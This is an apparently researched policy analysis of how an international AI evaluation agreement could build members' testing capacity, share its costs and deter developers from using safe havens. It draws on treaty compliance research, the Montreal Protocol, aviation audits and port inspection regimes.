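Chayes and Chayes (1993) argued in *On Compliance* that most treaty breaches are not deliberate. They assumed that states tend to keep their agreements, and admitted that nobody can prove or disprove this. For example, it is hard to say how Iraq's years of respect for the borders of Turkey and Jordan should count against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They chose this assumption because it is more useful for improving compliance. A government has usually shaped a treaty to suit its interests before signing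 it, and its officials save effort by following the rule instead of repeatedly reconsidering it.

On this view, breaches mostly come from vague rules, weak administrations and social or economic changes that a government cannot control. The remedies are money, technical help, clearer rules and more openness. Sanctions matter less because they are expensive, hard to organise and often ineffective.

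Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that compliance was high but doubted the explanation. They imagined orchestras that rehearse less but make no more mistakes at concerts, because they have switched to easier music. A school board member who counts only the mistakes concludes that rehearsals are useless. Governments may similarly sign treaties that ask little more than they would have done anyway. Downs and his co-authors called the size of the change a treaty requires its "depth", and argued that deeper treaties need stronger enforcement.

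They illustrated this with two countries that each start with a 100% tariff. Each gains if both cut tariffs, but gains more in the short run by cheating. In their model, threatening to retaliate for two periods is enough to support a 5% cut. Even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot support a cut of more than about 37%, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating.

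Both arguments apply to an AI agreement, but to different duties. A duty to read reports is shallow, because a health ministry wants to know whether a model is dangerous anyway. The main obstacle is a shortage of people qualified to read them. A duty on a host state to delay its own company's most profitable product is deep, and training would not reduce the cost of the delay.

Tanja Börzel and colleagues tested both explanations in *Obstinate and Inefficient* (2010), using more than 6,300 cases from 1978 to 1999 in which the European Commission had formally accused a member state of breaking EU law. They measured power by factors such as economic size and voting weight, and capacity partly by the efficiency of the civil service. Both power and capacity affected compliance. Powerful states broke the rules most, and small states with efficient administrations complied best. Italy, a large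 state with a weak administration, had one of the worst records, while Denmark had one of the best. Britain was as powerful as Italy but had a more efficient civil service, and it complied much better.

The study is limited because the Commission can only accuse governments of breaches it notices and chooses to pursue. The EU's members were also fairly rich by world standards. Differences in capacity among the agreement's 20 members would be much larger, so weak administration could explain more of the failures than it did in the EU. The finding about power is more worrying, because the agreement's most powerful members are the two host states. Capacity-building can make the other 18 more reliable, but it does not address non-compliance by a host state, which would do the most damage.

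### Three levels of capacity

A non-testing member could aim for one of three levels:

1. It can read an evaluation critically, decide whether to rely on it and restrict a model at home.
2. It can also test released models in its own languages and for the uses that matter locally.
3. It can also test unreleased models for severe dangers, such as help with a biological weapon.

Most current budgets are unpublished, so the estimates below are rough and based on launch announcements, older figures and the number of people who worked on the joint exercises.

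| Level | Staff | Cost per year | Time to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read critically | 3–5 | About $0.6 million | 1–2 years |
| 2. Test released models locally | 8–15, plus part-time language reviewers | $2–5 million | 2–3 years |
| 3. Test unreleased models | 100 or more | $50–100 million | 3–5 years, if developers grant access |

The level 1 row is the least certain because no institute does only level 1. A workable team might have a statistician, a security engineer, a lawyer and a coordinator who can call on the country's own virologists. Four people at $125,000 each, including overheads, would cost $500,000, and the rest of the budget would pay for training and travel. Kenya's contribution to the joint exercise on AI agents suggests that a team of this size can do useful work.

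The staff range for level 2 is roughly based on the South Korean and Singaporean teams in the same exercise. Canada announced its institute in 2024 with a budget of C$50 million over five years, or about US$7 million a year, but that money also pays for research that a small country would not need.

The UK institute is the best guide to level 3. In 2025, it had more than 100 technical staff and reported yearly funding of £66 million. Britain set up the institute's predecessor in spring 2023 and was testing an unreleased Anthropic model by June 2024, which is faster than the table suggests. However, Britain started with £100 million and could recruit people who already knew the work, and few of the 14 could do the same. *AI Safety Institutes*, an early article on the OECD's AI policy site, notes that Britain hired top researchers from large AI companies and then opened an office in San Francisco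 to be near more of them.

All 14 members need level 1, because each must judge reports and be ready to restrict a model. None needs level 3 for any of its duties. A member needs company registrars and people who can inspect a data centre to refuse shelter to a developer, and lawyers to pass a submission law, but it doesn't need an evaluator for either task.

Level 2 is harder to classify. The agreement already expects the 14 to supply test tasks in their own languages and people to mark the answers, but other members can run the models. According to UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, the UN's scientific panel on AI also sees evaluation sets developed with native speakers as a way for countries to check how models perform locally.

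A member that tested six models a year in two languages, with 1,000 prompts in each language, would have 12,000 answers to mark. If two people each spent three minutes on every answer, the marking would take 1,200 hours a year, which is less than one full-time job. Writing good prompts and fixing broken software would take longer.

A small team also has to choose its tests well. According to UK AISI's summary, the French institute advises evaluators with limited resources to first identify the decision their work will inform and what result would change it. They should then run a light test, and go deeper only if it finds something. A ministry about to approve a chatbot for rural clinics could start with 50 questions that nurses actually ask. Singapore's institute advises evaluators in the same situation to test the whole product in a realistic setting, because the model is only one part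 of it.

Making every member reach level 3 would be wasteful. At the midpoint of each cost range, capacity for 14 members would cost about $8 million a year at level 1, $49 million at level 2 and $1 billion at level 3. The $1 billion would pay for 14 more teams, when each model needs only three.

### Ozone offices

The Montreal Protocol has the best-known programme of this kind. In 1990 its members agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay the extra costs developing countries incur in meeting the treaty's controls. By about 2020, donors had contributed more than $4 billion, and the projects it paid for had ended the use or production of over 450,000 tonnes of ozone-damaging chemicals, weighted by the damage they do. Members agreed a record budget of $965 million for 2024 to 2026.

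Most of the money went to industry, for example to convert a refrigerator factory to a different coolant. A much smaller share paid for national ozone offices in more than 140 countries. These offices collect data, draft import rules, arrange training for customs officers and technicians, and meet their counterparts from neighbouring countries through regional networks. Since 2022, a country with very low consumption has been entitled to at least $60,000 a year for its office. That is perhaps a tenth of the cost of a level 1 AI team, but the funding is regular, so an official can plan a career around it.

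The Fund's governance probably helped too. Its executive committee has seven members from developing countries and seven from other countries, and any vote needs a majority in each group as well as two-thirds overall. Neither group could therefore control spending alone, which stopped donors from funding only what suited their own exporters and recipients from voting themselves unlimited money.

It's hard to say how much of the treaty's success is due to the Fund, because developing countries also faced trade restrictions and could buy cheaper substitutes as the market grew. Funding also did not guarantee compliance. In 1999, the Fund approved $150 million to help China close its CFC factories. In 2018, atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of one of these gases, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. A study the following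 year traced a large part of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the discovery and a Chinese crackdown. China had the national capacity to comply, but somebody still found it profitable to cheat, much as Downs and his co-authors would have expected.

The comparison with AI is also limited because the Fund could stop paying for a factory once it was converted, while evaluators soon fall behind if they stop learning. The regular grant for an ozone office is therefore a better model for supporting them than the larger payments to industry.

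### Aviation inspectors

Aviation has a less flattering record, and perhaps a more realistic one. Since 1999, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) has audited how well each state oversees the safety of its airlines, airports and air traffic control. A state's score is the percentage of audit questions it answers satisfactorily. The average rose from a little over 60% in 2013 to a little under 70% a decade later. In its plan, ICAO had asked every state to reach 75% by 2022, but even the average fell short.

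States have tended to score particularly badly on having enough qualified technical staff. A government can copy another country's aviation law in a few months, but training an inspector may take years, and an airline can then hire that inspector away with a higher salary. AI evaluators would be at least as easy to hire away.

Assistance has worked better where failure had consequences. In 2015, ICAO found serious weaknesses in how Thailand certified its airlines and published a red flag against the country. Japan and South Korea restricted new flights by Thai carriers, and the United States downgraded Thailand's safety rating. Thailand created a new aviation authority, hired British experts and checked its airlines again. ICAO removed the flag in October 2017, but the United States did not restore Thailand's rating until 2025.

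Thailand needed both the foreign experts and a reason to hire them quickly. An AI agreement could publish each member's result in the trial on evaluation reports, along with the help that member had requested and received. If a member failed after the promised trainers never arrived, readers could see that whoever had promised them was at fault.

### What exists for AI

Kenya was an early test of whether membership of a network builds capacity. Italy and Germany had signed the 2024 statement that led to what is now NAAIMES, and both were possible founding members. In September 2024 the American government announced that Kenya would take the final place instead, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). Kenya has since shown that it can do most of the staff side of level 2, but membership has not given it the computing power to run its own tasks.

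Free software has probably helped more institutes than any fund so far. The UK institute released its testing software, Inspect, in 2024. Users can connect it to different models, give those models tools, run a test in an isolated environment and read a full log afterwards. A companion collection contains more than 100 ready-made tests. In July 2026, the institute presented its new Engineering Playbook to other network members in Seoul.

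Such tools can save a new team months of programming and make it easier to repeat somebody else's test. But a developer may have trained its model on the public tests, and the most sensitive tests are not public. If everyone uses the same software, its faults will affect everyone's results, so at least one team testing each model should use different software.

Cooperation between richer countries is growing, but its terms are often vague. UK AISI's *UK-Germany Joint Statement on advanced AI safety and security* describes a shared aim of understanding and managing AI risks, without giving a budget or the number of staff to be exchanged. Germany is building a new institute and could learn much from British engineers. It can also afford to pay for their help, unlike many of the other countries that need it.

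### Money and promises

The United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) sets out the most ambitious plan. It sorts countries into five tiers, from "AI nascent" to "AI developers", and proposes a Global Fund for AI that would start with $1 billion to $3 billion and aim to move a group of countries up from the lowest tier over two to four years. The money would come mainly from governments and charities. Technology companies could also donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of certain transactions, much as a charge on airline tickets has raised over $2.5 billion for global health since 2006.

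In February 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres set the fund's target at $3 billion, according to Global Issues' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026). The text of his speech in the Daily Tribune (2026) lists the fund's purposes as skills, data, affordable computing power and "inclusive ecosystems". Even a fully funded programme might therefore train very few people to test AI, though it could train many to use it.

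The UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. Many countries are also short of people who can respond when something goes wrong. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) cites World Bank figures of 500 cyber incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones. If a hospital in a low-income country is attacked, another response team might help it more than another AI evaluation would.

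The summit, whose organisers had not planned a negotiated outcome, issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants also proposed shared regional pools of graphics processors, the chips that run most AI models. Neither the Call nor the proposal had a reported funding amount.

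Barbadian prime minister Mia Mottley said, when asked, that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency, and that she wanted this to be a condition of sale, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). This is close to the emergency power in the example agreement. A country with a level 1 team could use such a switch if the team knew when it was needed.

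| Source of help | Amount | Status in late 2026 | Would it pay for evaluation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Digital Cooperation Fund | $8.6 million | Committed by March 2026 | Hardly: it supports AI governance talks and other digital projects |
| Global Fund for AI | $3 billion | Target | Possibly, as part of basic AI capacity |
| Africa's proposed AI fund | $60 billion | Announced in 2025 | Unclear |
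| Regional processor pools | None stated | Proposal | Yes, if evaluators get a share of the time |
| Inspect and similar tools | Free | Available now | Yes, but not for the staff who use them |

The first row comes from the Digital Cooperation Fund's *An Open, Free and Secure Digital Future for All* (2026), which counts commitments since November 2023. The target for the Global Fund is about 350 times as large as those commitments. The gap gives some idea of how much donors have been willing to pay for international work in this area, but it does not show that they broke a promise, because the two funds have different purposes.

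The UN's own report notes that several of the larger announcements did not clearly identify where the money would come from, and that 48 vulnerable countries outside Africa might get nothing from the funds announced by mid-2025. It also warns of duplication, competing funds and pilot projects that never grow. An agreement's drafters should count only signed donor commitments that specify a date and a purpose, and should not start a member's grace period on the assumption that other money will arrive.

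### Can new institutes keep up?

The strongest argument against building members' own capacity is that frontier models change faster than new institutes can learn to test them. If an institute needed four years to reach level 3, 24 frontier models would be released in that time, at the example's rate of six a year. Its first staff would have trained on models that nobody uses any more. Donors might do better to give the money to the UK institute and ask it to test more.

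The strength of this argument depends on how quickly each skill goes out of date. If a team takes *b* months to build a set of test tasks that stays useful for *u* months, it must spend *b*/*u* of its time replacing outdated tasks. For a set of cyber tasks that takes nine months to build and lasts 12, that share is 75%. If faster progress cuts the set's useful life to six months, the share rises to 150%, and the team cannot keep its tests current even by working on them full time.

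The skills needed to read test results last longer. An official who learned in 2024 to ask how many attempts the model had, or whether its safeguards were on, would still be asking the right questions now. New problems appear, such as models that recognise when they are being tested, but an annual course could cover most of them. The objection is therefore a good reason not to bring all 14 members to level 3, but a fairly weak reason not to bring them to level 1.

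Regional pooling is the most promising answer for level 2. Several Pacific island states already share aviation inspectors through a regional office, because none has enough aircraft to keep a full team busy. A server for AI tests would also be underused if each member bought its own. If testing one open-weight model takes two weeks, a member that tests six a year uses the server for only 12 weeks. Four such members could share one server, and four servers would be enough for all 14.

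Three regional centres at about $4 million each would cost $12 million a year. With $8 million for the 14 national teams, the whole programme would cost roughly $20 million, or $3.4 million for each of the six frontier models. The levy that pays the evaluators could cover this without adding much to the cost of developing a frontier model. However, the centres could not make national decisions for their members, and the members would have to agree on who hosts each centre. A centre in the region's richest country may hire mostly that country's graduates.

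Computing power is the most visible part of AI capacity and perhaps the least scarce. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reports that the UN's scientific panel found countries can adapt models at modest cost with rented computers, openly available models and carefully chosen local data. The panel also found that, of the parts of AI capacity, data could be reused most widely but was attracting the least investment. A regional pool should therefore spend part of its budget on people who write and check test questions, even if this means buying fewer processors.

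Specialisation would reduce the work further. *AI Safety Institutes* suggests that countries could divide testing by region or subject. If three institutes shared the cyber tasks in the example above, each would spend 25% of its time on replacements instead of 75%. If the tasks lasted only six months, each would spend 50%. Kenya, where many people pay by phone, would be a sensible place to develop tests for payment fraud. But a single specialist team can lose its funding or miss something, so every subject needs a second team that writes some tasks independently.

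Members can use AI models to draft test tasks, write the code that runs them, translate reports and read thousands of test records overnight. A ministry with four officials may have no other way to examine the records. Because the automated judges in the joint exercises were lenient, a ministry could use a model to find suspicious passages and have a person judge them. It could check the model by planting ten known faults in old records and counting how many the model reports.

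A ministry also creates a conflict of interest if it uses a developer's newest model to check a report on that model. An open-weight model from another company, running on the regional server, would be a safer assistant, even if it is a few months behind. AI assistance should gradually lower the cost of levels 1 and 2. It helps less with level 3, because the testing institutes get faster too, and a new institute would still need access to the model and a secure place to run it.

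### Signs that a programme is failing

Staff departures are the most obvious warning sign. In a team of four, if each official has a 10% chance of leaving each year, the chance of losing at least two in a year is about 5%. It rises to about 35% if each has a 30% chance of leaving. A team that loses half its members just before a difficult release may be unable to judge the reports. The secretariat should also ask where people went. The team can still consult an official who moves to the national cyber agency, but one who joins a frontier developer abroad is a loss to the country and may have a conflict of interest.

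Higher pay would help keep staff, but a small government cannot match what an AI company pays. The government could require two years of service after an expensive course, or offer a year at a testing institute to those who stay. *AI Safety Institutes* also recommends secondments for countries that lack expertise. A long secondment in London can lead to a job there, though, so Britain would be wise to send some of its engineers to those countries too.

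Other signs are easier to miss because the programme looks busy. An annual report may list workshops and certificates while the number of officials who pass the trial stays the same. A regional server may sit idle because there is no budget for electricity or reviewers. Consultants may write every assessment for a ministry and leave with the knowledge when their contract ends. If the testing institutes never use the tasks a member supplies, someone should find out whether the tasks are poor or the institutes are ignoring them.

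The secretariat could also track how often each ministry disagrees with the evaluators. A ministry that accepts every report for three years may have received only good ones, so the secretariat could test its officials with a practice report that contains a serious planted fault. If the officials miss the fault, they need more training. If they find it, but their minister keeps approving every model from a country that buys most of the member's exports, the problem is no longer a lack of capacity.

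## Preventing free-riding and safe havens

Members free-ride when they enjoy an agreement's benefits without contributing their fair share. More training will not help when a government expects others to pay for the tests, or when it could do more but prefers its lighter duties. An agreement can also fail if there is a safe haven, a jurisdiction where developers can move to avoid testing.

The same penalties would not suit all these cases. Expelling a member for underpaying would not raise any money, and it would create another place where a developer might escape the rules. A member that says it is unable to comply may be telling the truth. A developer that moves abroad is not a party to the agreement, so members can reach it only through its computers, suppliers and customers.

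### Why the largest member pays most

In the summer of 1965, Zeckhauser and Mancur Olson, two young economists at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had to find an argument that would persuade the NATO allies to spend more on their common defence. They concluded that the allies were contributing about what anyone should expect. Zeckhauser (2015) recalls in *Mancur Olson and the Tragedy of the Unbalanced Commons* that their superiors found this answer extremely disappointing.

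Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, assume that each country acts in its own interest, buying defence until another unit costs more than it is worth to that country. A large country has more to protect, so it keeps buying after a small ally would stop. Its purchases also protect the ally, which then has even less reason to spend. The large country still stops too early, because it ignores what another unit would be worth to its allies.

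The same thing can happen with testing. Suppose an evaluation costs $2 million and each team has an independent 60% chance of finding a danger, as before. Without tests, dangers in a new model would cost one large member $10 million on average and each of the other 19 members $1 million. A test that finds a danger prevents the loss.

| Evaluation | Added chance of finding a danger | Value to the large member | Value to each other member | Value to all 20 |
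|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | $6.0 million | $0.60 million | $17.4 million |
| Second | 24% | $2.4 million | $0.24 million | $7.0 million |
| Third | 9.6% | $0.96 million | $0.10 million | $2.8 million |
| Fourth | 3.8% | $0.38 million | $0.04 million | $1.1 million |

The large member pays for two evaluations and the others pay for none. Nobody pays for a third, although it would be worth more to the whole group than it costs.

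The NATO figures for 1964 fit the theory moderately well. The United States spent 9.0% of its national product on defence and Luxembourg 1.7%. Across the 14 members, the rank correlation between the size of the economy and the share spent on defence was 0.49, which was statistically significant. Portugal was the main exception, with one of the smallest economies and the second-highest share, 7.7%. Without Portugal, the correlation rises to about 0.73. Excluding a case that fits badly always improves the fit, but there is a good reason to treat Portugal as an exception, because it was fighting to keep Angola and so had its own reasons to maintain an army.

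Host states also have private reasons to test frontier models. Their security services want to know what a new model can do to their own networks, whatever other governments contribute. One good test can serve everyone, so low contributions from the 14 non-testing members are tolerable as long as the hosts and other testing members would run enough tests anyway.

Underpayment becomes harmful when it prevents a worthwhile test, such as the third one in the table, or when the main payer starts choosing which dangers the evaluators look for. Money also can't replace every contribution. Even if a rich member pays a poor one's share of the testing budget, only the poor member can refuse to shelter a developer on its territory.

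The large member is unlikely to make the small members pay by threatening to withdraw its own contribution. Olson and Zeckhauser point out that a large ally would lose more than a small one if it did so, which gives the small ally little reason to believe the threat. They propose instead that members share the cost of each additional unit in proportion to how much each benefits from it. In the testing example, the large member would pay 10/29 of the cost of each evaluation, or about 34%, and each of the others would pay about 3.4%. The third evaluation would then cost the large member $0.69 million and bring it $0.96 million in benefits. All 20 members would want the third evaluation, and none would want a fourth.

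### Dividing a $200 million budget

Nobody can measure those benefits reliably, so governments usually use a formula instead. Suppose the members create a joint testing body that costs $200 million a year. Each host state has a national income of $16 trillion, each of the four other testing members has $2.75 trillion, and each non-testing member has $0.5 trillion.

| Member | Equal shares | Shares by income | Shares by income, with a 22% cap |
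|---|---|---|---|
| Each of 2 host states | $10 million | $64 million | $44 million |
| Each of 4 other testing members | $10 million | $11 million | $17.1 million |
| Each of 14 non-testing members | $10 million | $2 million | $3.1 million |

With equal shares, the 14 non-testing members would pay 70% of the budget, though they have only 14% of the group's income. Each would pay more than 16 times the annual cost of a team that can read evaluation reports, so some would sensibly stay out of the agreement and fund such a team instead. If shares were set by income, every member would pay 0.0004% of its national income.

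However, the two hosts would then provide 64% of the budget of the body that tests their own companies, and the body would lose almost a third of its budget if one of them stopped paying. Olson and Zeckhauser noticed a similar danger at the United Nations in the 1960s, when other members' unpaid contributions pushed up the American share until it threatened the organisation's independence. The UN now caps any one country's share of its regular budget at 22%. With the same cap here, the body would lose $44 million if a host stopped paying, and a reserve of that size would keep it running for a year while members replaced the money.

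The levy on developers described earlier could replace these contributions, at about $33 million for each of the six models. That would avoid arguments in 20 parliaments, but the body's income would fall if developers released fewer models, so combining the levy with contributions is safer.

A member that falls behind on its payments should face a penalty, but it should still receive warnings about dangerous models, because its hospitals and neighbours need them. Under the UN Charter, a country that owes two years of contributions can lose its vote in the General Assembly. A similar rule for the testing budget would be mild, but it would stop members that don't pay from voting on how to spend the money.

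### Members that plead incapacity

Governments have argued for decades at the World Trade Organization (WTO) over who deserves lighter obligations. Developing countries can get more time to apply new rules, smaller commitments and practical help, which the WTO calls special and differential treatment. The WTO does not define "developing country", and members declare their own status, although others can challenge their use of a particular provision.

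The United States proposed to withhold this treatment, in current and future negotiations, from four categories of country. According to Chatham House, these were members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) or countries that had begun to join it, G20 members, countries the World Bank classes as high-income, and countries with at least 0.5% of world goods trade. More than 30 countries fell into at least one category. China and India led the opposition and defended self-declaration as a fundamental rule.

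Such criteria are clear but would classify AI evaluators poorly. Canada falls into all four categories but has no documented model runs in the joint exercises, while Singapore, which is not in the G20, led all three.

China changed its position on 23 September 2025, when Premier Li Qiang announced that it would not seek new special treatment in current or future WTO negotiations, as Xinhua's *China's decision not to seek new special treatment at WTO* (2025) reported. Brazil, Singapore and South Korea had made similar promises in 2019. But according to Lenk's *China renounces special and differential treatment as a developing country*, China kept its developing-country status and the terms it already had. It had joined the WTO on stricter terms than most developing countries. Experts disagree about how much special treatment has affected the results of negotiations.

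The announcement shows that a powerful country may give up lighter duties when it begins to lose diplomatic goodwill by keeping them. But China made the announcement almost 24 years after joining the WTO, by which time it had the world's second-largest economy. Under an AI agreement, a member with a frontier developer must accept full duties sooner than that.

The WTO's members have not changed the underlying rule. At their conference in March 2026, they drew up an agenda for talks on how special treatment should apply to countries at different stages of development, but a dispute over digital trade kept them from formally adopting it, according to IISD's *World Trade Organization 14th Ministerial Conference Outcomes*. The WTO (2026) reported that China, India and the United Kingdom made proposals in October on members' differing capacities. Trade β Blog's *WTO REFORM* (2026) saw little prospect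 of agreement, with the next ministerial conference not due until 2028. WTO's *Members consider pragmatic approaches to talks on special and differential treatment* (2026) records that by late November delegates were discussing two narrower proposals on customs valuation and the balance of payments.

Drafters of an AI agreement should therefore settle the rule before any government has a status to defend. The WTO's Trade Facilitation Agreement, in force since 2017, is a better model than the WTO's general rule. Under that agreement, a developing country classifies each customs measure by whether it can apply the measure at once, needs more time, or needs both time and help. The country still makes the first judgement itself, but it has to specify what it will do and by when.

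In the example agreement, the secretariat could check a member's claim of incapacity by offering help. If a member says it cannot train officials to read evaluation reports, the secretariat could offer to pay the $0.6 million a year that a small team costs. A willing government gains from accepting, but one that wants to keep its excuse has a reason to refuse, because it would no longer qualify for lighter duties once it had a trained team. The grace period should end after two refusals. Some governments may reasonably distrust foreign trainers, so the offer should include a choice of trainers from several countries.

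The secretariat can also compare what a government tells different audiences. If a ministry advertises its AI institute to investors, it will struggle to claim that none of its staff can read a test report.

Members should not suddenly lose help when they graduate, either. A government that expects to lose its funding as soon as it passes a test has an incentive to fail it. The March conference also failed to agree on longer special treatment for countries that leave the UN's group of least developed countries. Two more years of support after graduation would cost about $1.2 million per member at this level.

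### What ports do about badly run ships

A developer looking for a safe haven is much like a shipowner choosing where to register a ship. Many countries run open registries, which accept foreign-owned ships. According to UNCTAD's *Maritime and other transport* (2026), the three largest registries by carrying capacity are in Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands, while owners in Greece, China and Japan have the largest fleets. An owner who dislikes one country's safety rules can therefore choose another's without relocating.

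An AI company could change its place of registration almost as easily as a ship can, but its best customers would stay where they are. Those customers' governments therefore have some power over the company, much as a port has power over any ship that wants to unload there.

European countries and Canada use that power through the Paris Memorandum of Understanding, or Paris MoU. Their inspectors board foreign ships in port, detain those with serious faults, and can refuse entry to ships that repeatedly break the rules. They treat ships registered in countries outside the safety treaties no more favourably than others, so an owner gains nothing in these ports by registering a ship in one of those countries.

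Every year, the Paris MoU also publishes white, grey and black lists of flag states, based on their ships' record. Paris MoU's *White, Grey and Black List* covers flags with at least 30 inspections over three years. The calculation starts from a detention rate of 7% and allows for chance. For *N* inspections, the limits are

0.07*N* ± (0.5 + 1.645√(*N* × 0.07 × 0.93))

A flag goes on the white list if it has fewer detentions than the lower limit, and on the black list if it has more than the upper limit. For Panama's 5,731 inspections, the limits are 369 and 433, so its 338 detentions put it on the white list. The table shows some results from the Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

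| Flag | Inspections, 2023–25 | Detentions | Detention rate | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 1,163 | 15 | 1.3% | White |
| Marshall Islands | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2% | White |
| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% | White |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | White |
| South Korea | 219 | 9 | 4.1% | Grey |
| Comoros | 254 | 59 | 23.2% | Black |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 31.9% | Black |

South Korea has a lower detention rate than Panama but ranks worse on the Paris MoU's lists, because its 219 inspections are too few to rule out luck. More importantly, the three largest open registries are all on the white list. Panama returned to it after several years on the grey list. The Maritime Executive's *Panama Ship Registry Returns to Paris MoU "White List"* (2026) reports that Panama's authorities checked ships more carefully before registering them and cancelled more registrations.

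DeSombre (2006), in *Flagging Standards*, found a similar pattern across the industry. Open registries compete by offering lower standards, but ports, trade unions and international bodies can take away that advantage by shutting out the worst ships. In the resulting race to the middle, open registries raised their standards, while traditional maritime states lowered theirs somewhat by creating second registries.

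The inspections have not removed all bad ships. The Paris MoU (2026) refused entry to 19 ships in 2025, more than in the previous few years, and the detention rate rose slightly to 4.18%. A larger problem is the "shadow fleet", perhaps 600 ageing tankers that mostly carry oil from Russia, Iran and Venezuela in defiance of sanctions. When the big registries expelled such ships, many moved to smaller registries, including those of Gabon, Comoros and Cameroon. The tankers usually avoid ports that would inspect them. A developer that sold only to countries outside the agreement would likewise be beyond the members' reach.

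Officials in a non-testing member could still check that the three teams had reported on a model and that the fingerprint of the version on sale matched the one in the reports. They would not need to evaluate the model themselves before it went on sale.

The Paris MoU's published lists would be harder to copy. At six frontier models a year, all developers together would produce only 18 in three years, fewer than the MoU's minimum of 30 inspections for a single flag. A ranking of host states by their models' test results would therefore be mostly noise. The secretariat could instead publish facts that need no statistics, such as which states have a submission law and which have let an untested model go on sale.

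### Making sales depend on testing

The Montreal Protocol applied the same pressure to whole countries. From 1990, its members had to stop importing CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and they later stopped exporting CFCs to them. They also banned imports of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, from those countries. The bans did not apply to a country outside the treaty if it could show that it met the treaty's limits.

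Members also considered a ban on goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFCs. They dropped the idea because customs officers could not have identified the goods. Scholars often cite the trade measures as one reason South Korea joined in 1992. All UN members had joined by 2009, but the trade measures were not the only reason, since the Multilateral Fund also drew in developing countries.

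*Climate Clubs* (2015), by the economist William Nordhaus, formally models the idea. The model divides the world into 15 regions, each of which decides whether to join a club. Members charge at least an agreed price for carbon emissions and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. Without the tariff, no club with a worthwhile carbon price survived, because each region did better by leaving the cuts to others. A tariff of a few per cent attracted almost every region when the carbon price was $25 a tonne, but at $100 a tonne even a 10% tariff attracted few.

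These results support the point Downs and his co-authors made about depth, since a more demanding club needs a heavier penalty. They also depend on Nordhaus's assumption that outsiders do not retaliate. Still, they are encouraging for AI testing, because testing costs very little compared with the value of access to the members' markets.

Robert Trager and colleagues applied the approach to AI in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), proposing an international organisation that would certify jurisdictions instead of companies. It would check whether a state's AI rules and enforcement met an international standard. Scholefield and colleagues give the suggested threshold for regulation as 10^24 operations of training computation. Participating states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from an uncertified jurisdiction, and could stop exporting AI chips to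 it.

Certifying states would let a small organisation deal with 20 governments, which is easier than dealing with every developer. But the import ban would be hard to enforce, as with the circuit boards, because a car may contain software that an uncertified model helped to write, and a customs officer could find no trace of it. Certifying states would also penalise careful developers for their governments' failings. And if the United States lost its certificate, other countries would have to decide whether to stop importing a large share of American goods, and it is hard to imagine that they would.

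Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes using the supply of chips instead, through a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The NPT allows exports of nuclear material only to states that accept safeguards. Members of the chip agreement would export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to states that an international agency had found to supervise their developers properly. They would first give each chip an identity number and record its owners, then carry out random audits, then require security features in the chips themselves, and only then withhold chips from states that stayed out.

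Belfield's argument for this approach is strong in some respects. A few companies in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control essential steps in making these chips, so a small group of states could enforce the rule. Stockpiled chips also lose value quickly because newer ones soon replace them. The agreement would therefore work well against what Belfield calls a "compute haven", a state trying to attract developers with lax rules and imported chips.

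It would work less well against a large state that can eventually make its own chips. Belfield also expects smuggling and attempts to train models with fewer chips, and thinks an agency made up of American allies is more likely than one that includes China. Such an agency would exclude China, one of the example agreement's two host states.

Neither proposal has become an agreement. In January 2025, the Biden administration published a rule that sorted countries into three groups with different access to AI chips, which looked like a first step towards Belfield's idea. The Trump administration cancelled it that May, before most of it took effect. In December 2025, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to China in return for a share of the revenue. The American government still controls chip exports, but it has used that control more for bargaining and national advantage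 than for safety. The certifying organisation also looks unlikely, because the government opposes new international AI bodies.

Making testing a condition of sale has advanced further. The EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission restrict a model in the European market, and Barbados's prime minister has asked for a cut-off switch as a condition of sale. The simplest rule for the example agreement would ban the sale of untested frontier models in any member's territory, wherever the developer is based. Developers from outside the membership could submit their models for testing on the same terms as anyone else. Because the rule would not depend on a model's country of origin, members could also defend it more easily under trade law.

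### When exclusion deters a developer

Suppose a developer would save $50 million by avoiding the tests, and that it sells $1.4 billion worth of access to the model in the 20 member states. If *S* is the saving, *R* the revenue at risk and *p* the chance that members exclude the model, evasion does not pay when

*p* × *R* > *S*

The break-even probability is 50/1,400, or about 3.6%. Enforcement could be rather unreliable and still make exclusion more likely than that. If members detected half of all untested models and excluded a fifth of those they detected, the chance of exclusion would be 10%.

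The result depends on members acting together. Suppose $900 million of the sales are in the two host states, $300 million in the four other testing members and $200 million in the 14 non-testing members.

| Members that exclude the model | Sales at risk | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 | $1.4 billion | 3.6% |
| The 18 members that are not host states | $500 million | 10% |
| The 14 non-testing members | $200 million | 25% |
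| One average non-testing member | $14 million | None is high enough |

A single small country therefore cannot deter the developer even if it is certain to act, but the 14 together can if they act at least a quarter of the time.

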